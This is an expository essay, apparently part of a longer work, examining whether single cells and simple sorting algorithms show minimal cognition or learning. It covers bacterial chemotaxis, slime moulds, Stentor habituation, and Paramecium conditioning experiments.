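The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves towards food by *chemotaxis*, steering by the concentration of chemicals. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past. It has only two movements, the run and the tumble. In a run, its flagella turn together and push it forward for up to a few seconds. In a tumble, they turn the other way for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it facing a new direction, on average 60 degrees from the old one.

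When the concentration of an attractive chemical rises, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs toward higher concentrations last longer. Suppose it could move only back and forth along a line, and its runs averaged two seconds when the concentration was rising and one second when it was falling. Even if each tumble was equally likely to send it either way, it would on average get one second's travel closer to the chemical for every three seconds of swimming.

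Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, describe the two chemical pathways behind this. The fast one carries a signal from the receptors to the flagella in milliseconds, and a drop in attractant strengthens the signal to tumble. The slower one adds small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors or removes them. Over seconds to minutes, this cancels the effect of any constant concentration.

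For example, a bacterium that has adapted to a concentration of 10 units tumbles at its normal rate. If it moves to 20 units, it tumbles less at first, but returns to normal once the methyl groups have adjusted. If it then drifts back to 10, it tumbles more than it did there before, because it has adapted to 20.

Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback. Like the heating controller that cancelled a constant draught, the bacterium learns one number, although it loses the number within minutes. The rule connecting receptors, methyl groups and flagella stays the same.

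### Where minimal cognition begins

Van Duijn and colleagues count chemotaxis as *minimal cognition*, the simplest process that deserves to be called cognition. They place it between two older views. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that all living things are cognitive because they maintain their own organization in changing surroundings. Van Duijn and colleagues object that this leaves no way to distinguish a rabbit's cognition from a carrot's. Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators held that cognition requires a nervous system, whose signals can vary independently of the body's chemistry. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that the bacterium's signalling system already has this independence.

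They set the threshold at *sensorimotor coordination*, in which an organism senses its surroundings and moves in response. *E. coli* switches on the genes for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, but they classify this as metabolism because it changes only the bacterium's own chemistry, whereas chemotaxis changes its position.

This line seems to depend more on the kind of response than on how the organism uses information. An organism that switches to lactose also senses two things and responds usefully to the combination. Requiring that sensing and moving serve a living metabolism excludes a thermostat, but it would also exclude any robot, however much it learned.

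In *Active materials*, McGivern (2020) considers whether to include non-living materials too. Some of these propel themselves and can follow gradients or avoid obstacles. He argues that if such materials serve as minimal models of cognition, they must belong to the same class as the organisms they model, with the same basic features and general patterns of behaviour. The concept would then be very inclusive and set no threshold for a system to reach. None of these positions uses learning as the deciding criterion.

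### A slime mould in a maze

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread over several centimetres. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a small maze and put food at two places. It withdrew from the dead ends and usually kept a thick tube along the shortest route between the food. Later models explained this with a fixed rule: tubes that carry more fluid grow thicker and the others shrink. A slime mould that follows this rule can solve one maze without getting any better at the next.

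In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa, Nakagaki and others reported behaviour closer to pattern detection. They exposed slime moulds to three cold, dry spells at regular intervals, and the moulds slowed down each time. Many slowed down again when a fourth spell was due, even though the air stayed warm. The researchers suggested that the cell contains chemical oscillators with many different rhythms, and that regular spells synchronise the ones that match. If they are right, this is also identification, because the cell selects a rhythm from a range it already has.

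In a study published in 2016, Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour tested whether slime moulds show *habituation*, a gradual decline in response to something harmless that keeps happening. The slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine or caffeine to reach food. At first they hesitated, but after several days they crossed about as fast as slime moulds on a plain bridge. Those used to quinine still avoided caffeine, so they had not become less sensitive to everything. The aversion returned after two days without the substance.

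### Stentor and the taps

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single-celled animal that lives in ponds. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when he irritated it repeatedly, it first bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw in food), then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Two later researchers failed to reproduce this, and experts largely dismissed his result. But according to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), the two researchers had used a different species, and a 2019 experiment with *S. roeseli* supported Jennings.

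Jennings regarded the series of reactions as learning because the single-celled animal's later reactions were more effective. The series could also be a fixed program that tries the next reaction whenever the last one fails, like the switches in Ashby's homeostat. Such a program would still meet the definition used here, but the animal would learn only that its last attempt had not worked.

The evidence for habituation in the related species *Stentor coeruleus* is more detailed. This cell contracts into a ball when something taps its dish, and it can't feed while contracted, so it benefits from ignoring harmless taps. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, a preprint from Harvard, the researchers gave each cell 60 taps, let it rest for one to five hours, and gave it 60 more. They tested 100 cells in each of 12 combinations of tapping rate and rest, which produced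 144,000 responses. The cells contracted less and less, recovered towards their usual response during the rest, and habituated faster the second time.

A simple mechanism can produce the first part of this. Suppose each tap adds one unit to a store inside the cell, and half of the store drains away before the next tap. The store holds 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 units just before the first four taps, and this level approaches 1 as the taps continue. A cell that contracts less as its store fills will habituate, and will recover when the taps stop and the store drains.

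Once this store is empty, however, the cell is back in its original state, so it would habituate at the same rate again. Faster relearning requires another, longer-lasting memory. The researchers concluded that *Stentor* probably has a chain of such stores, each affecting the next.

*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Albright and colleagues, 2026) looks for the molecules involved. When the researchers blocked protein production with two drugs, the cells habituated faster, although such drugs have the opposite effect in animals with nervous systems. Gadye's *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery* suggests that the cell may store the memory by tagging proteins it already has, and that the drugs free resources for this. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) compares the machinery with that of neurons and suggests that learning may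 be a fundamental feature of life. The result shows that a cell can keep a memory without connections between neurons, but one species is little evidence for such a general claim about life.

### Can a single cell learn that one thing predicts another?

In *associative learning*, an organism learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal meant food. This is harder to demonstrate in a single cell. In 1952 the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported an experiment with *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria. She repeatedly dipped a wire into the culture, coating it with bacteria before every third dip. Afterwards, more of the trained animals clung to a clean wire than before training, and more than in an untrained group. A group exposed only to the clean wire showed no such change, so familiarity with the wire alone did not explain the result.

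Donald Jensen, another psychologist, objected in 1957 that the training had changed the fluid rather than the animals. Bacteria left near the wire might have attracted the animals to it. Gelber answered that she had routinely stirred the fluid between trials, but Jensen doubted that this had dispersed the bacteria. Two other researchers then repeated the experiment, stirred vigorously after the last training trial, and found that the effect disappeared.

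Gershman and colleagues think critics read too much into this result. Stirring also breaks the connection between wire and food, because the animals then meet bacteria where there is no wire. In other animals, this kind of experience weakens a learned response. Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's experiments convincing, and Gershman says in The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* that the criticism stuck because it fitted what people already assumed.

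But the stirring result fits both explanations, so it can't settle the dispute. A better test would be to move trained and untrained animals into fresh fluid and then offer both groups a clean wire. If only the trained group clung to it, leftover bacteria could not be the reason.

Researchers also disagreed about later experiments that paired vibration with electric shocks. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that one such experiment did not rule out *sensitization*, in which shocks make an animal react more strongly to everything. Gershman and colleagues give more weight to a control in which shocks and vibrations came at unrelated times, because the animals in that control did not learn to avoid the vibration.

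Gershman has since tested for associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. His team gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Refractor reports that the team found associative learning, though the study had not yet been peer reviewed. Here too, the result would be convincing only if the cells reacted to the weak tap because of its timing relative to the strong one, and not just because the strong taps had made them more reactive in general.

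### Numbers that sort themselves

A living cell may always contain some mechanism that nobody has discovered. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024) avoids this problem by studying short programs whose every step is known. It compares putting a row of numbers in order with the way bodies take shape. For example, if an experimenter scrambles a tadpole's facial features, the features still move to the right places as it becomes a frog.

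Normally one program moves all the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each element in the row its own copy of a rule, which never changes:

- *Bubble.* An element compares itself with its neighbours. It swaps with the left one if that is larger, or with the right one if that is smaller.
- *Insertion.* An element swaps with its left neighbour if that is larger, but only once everything to its left is in order.
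- *Selection.* An element aims for the leftmost place and swaps with whatever is there if that is larger. Otherwise it aims one place further right.

All three versions sorted the row. The researchers then "froze" some elements so that they no longer followed their rule. When three elements could not move at all, the Selection version finished with an average of 2.9 errors (elements smaller than the one before them), and the Bubble version with 5.4. An element stuck in the wrong place causes at least one error, so Selection's result of about one error per immovable element was very good. When other elements could still push the frozen ones, Bubble did better, with 2.6 errors to Selection's 13.2. In both conditions, the self-sorting versions made fewer errors than the usual programs.

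Zhang and colleagues also measured *delayed gratification*, their term for moving away from a goal to make more progress later. They tracked *sortedness*, the share of elements larger than the one before, and looked for falls followed by bigger rises. A fall of 10 points followed by a rise of 12 gets a score of 0.2. Bubble's average score was 0.24 with no frozen elements and 0.37 with three. They took this increase as evidence that the row was working around obstacles, since random backtracking would not depend on how many elements were frozen.

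In a third test, Zhang and colleagues mixed elements that followed different rules. When half used Bubble and half used Selection, elements with the same rule gathered together partway through, although no element could detect another's rule. The share of neighbours that matched rose from 0.5 to 0.72, then fell back as the sorting finished. In a control where the two labels stood for the same rule, the share peaked at 0.65, so most of the rise occurred even when the rules didn't differ. Their follow-up suggests that the rest may come from a difference in speed. Selection needs fewer than half as many swaps as Bubble, so its elements reach their places sooner.

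### Does a sorting rule have basal intelligence?

Zhang and colleagues define intelligence as some ability to reach goals despite barriers and unexpected challenges, an idea they take from the psychologist William James. They call the arrays' behaviour a minimal, or *basal*, form of intelligence because nobody wrote backtracking or clustering into the rules. They accept that everything the arrays do follows from those rules, but argue that people who assume a simple system has no such abilities may miss useful ways to predict and control it.

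The backtracking is less impressive given how it was measured. Take the row 3, 4, 1, 2, with no frozen elements. Its sortedness is 75%, counting the first element as in order. Bubble allows only one swap, between 4 and 1, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2 and lowers sortedness to 50%. Three more swaps complete the sort.

Another measure of progress is the number of pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are next to each other. The row starts with four such pairs, and each swap removes exactly one, as swapping two neighbours in the wrong order always does. By this measure, Bubble and Insertion never move away from the goal, however many elements are frozen. Frozen elements change which swaps occur, but they don't cause a temporary loss of progress that allows a larger gain later.

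Zhang and colleagues describe the elements' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no element checks whether its moves have helped. But each element compares numbers before it moves, so the array does sense. It doesn't learn, because each element never changes its rule and sorting one row doesn't make the array better at sorting the next. It also doesn't detect patterns, since it can't use a regularity in the starting order to predict the rest. The array is still robust, and its goal is easy to change, because reversing the comparison makes it sort from largest to smallest.

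### What a learning requirement would leave out

If intelligence required learning, the sorting arrays would not qualify. The slime mould would not qualify for its behaviour in the maze, but it would for getting used to a bitter bridge. The bacterium would qualify only because it stores one number for a few minutes, which is an odd reason to include it, since van Duijn and colleagues were impressed by how its sensing guides its movement. *Stentor* would qualify for learning to ignore taps, even if *Paramecium* never learned to associate a wire with food.

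Requiring learning would affect the wasp the most. Her memory of the state of each nest would still count as intelligent, but the inborn parts of digging a burrow, paralysing prey and storing it for young she will never meet would not. Those parts are far more elaborate than anything *Stentor* is known to learn.
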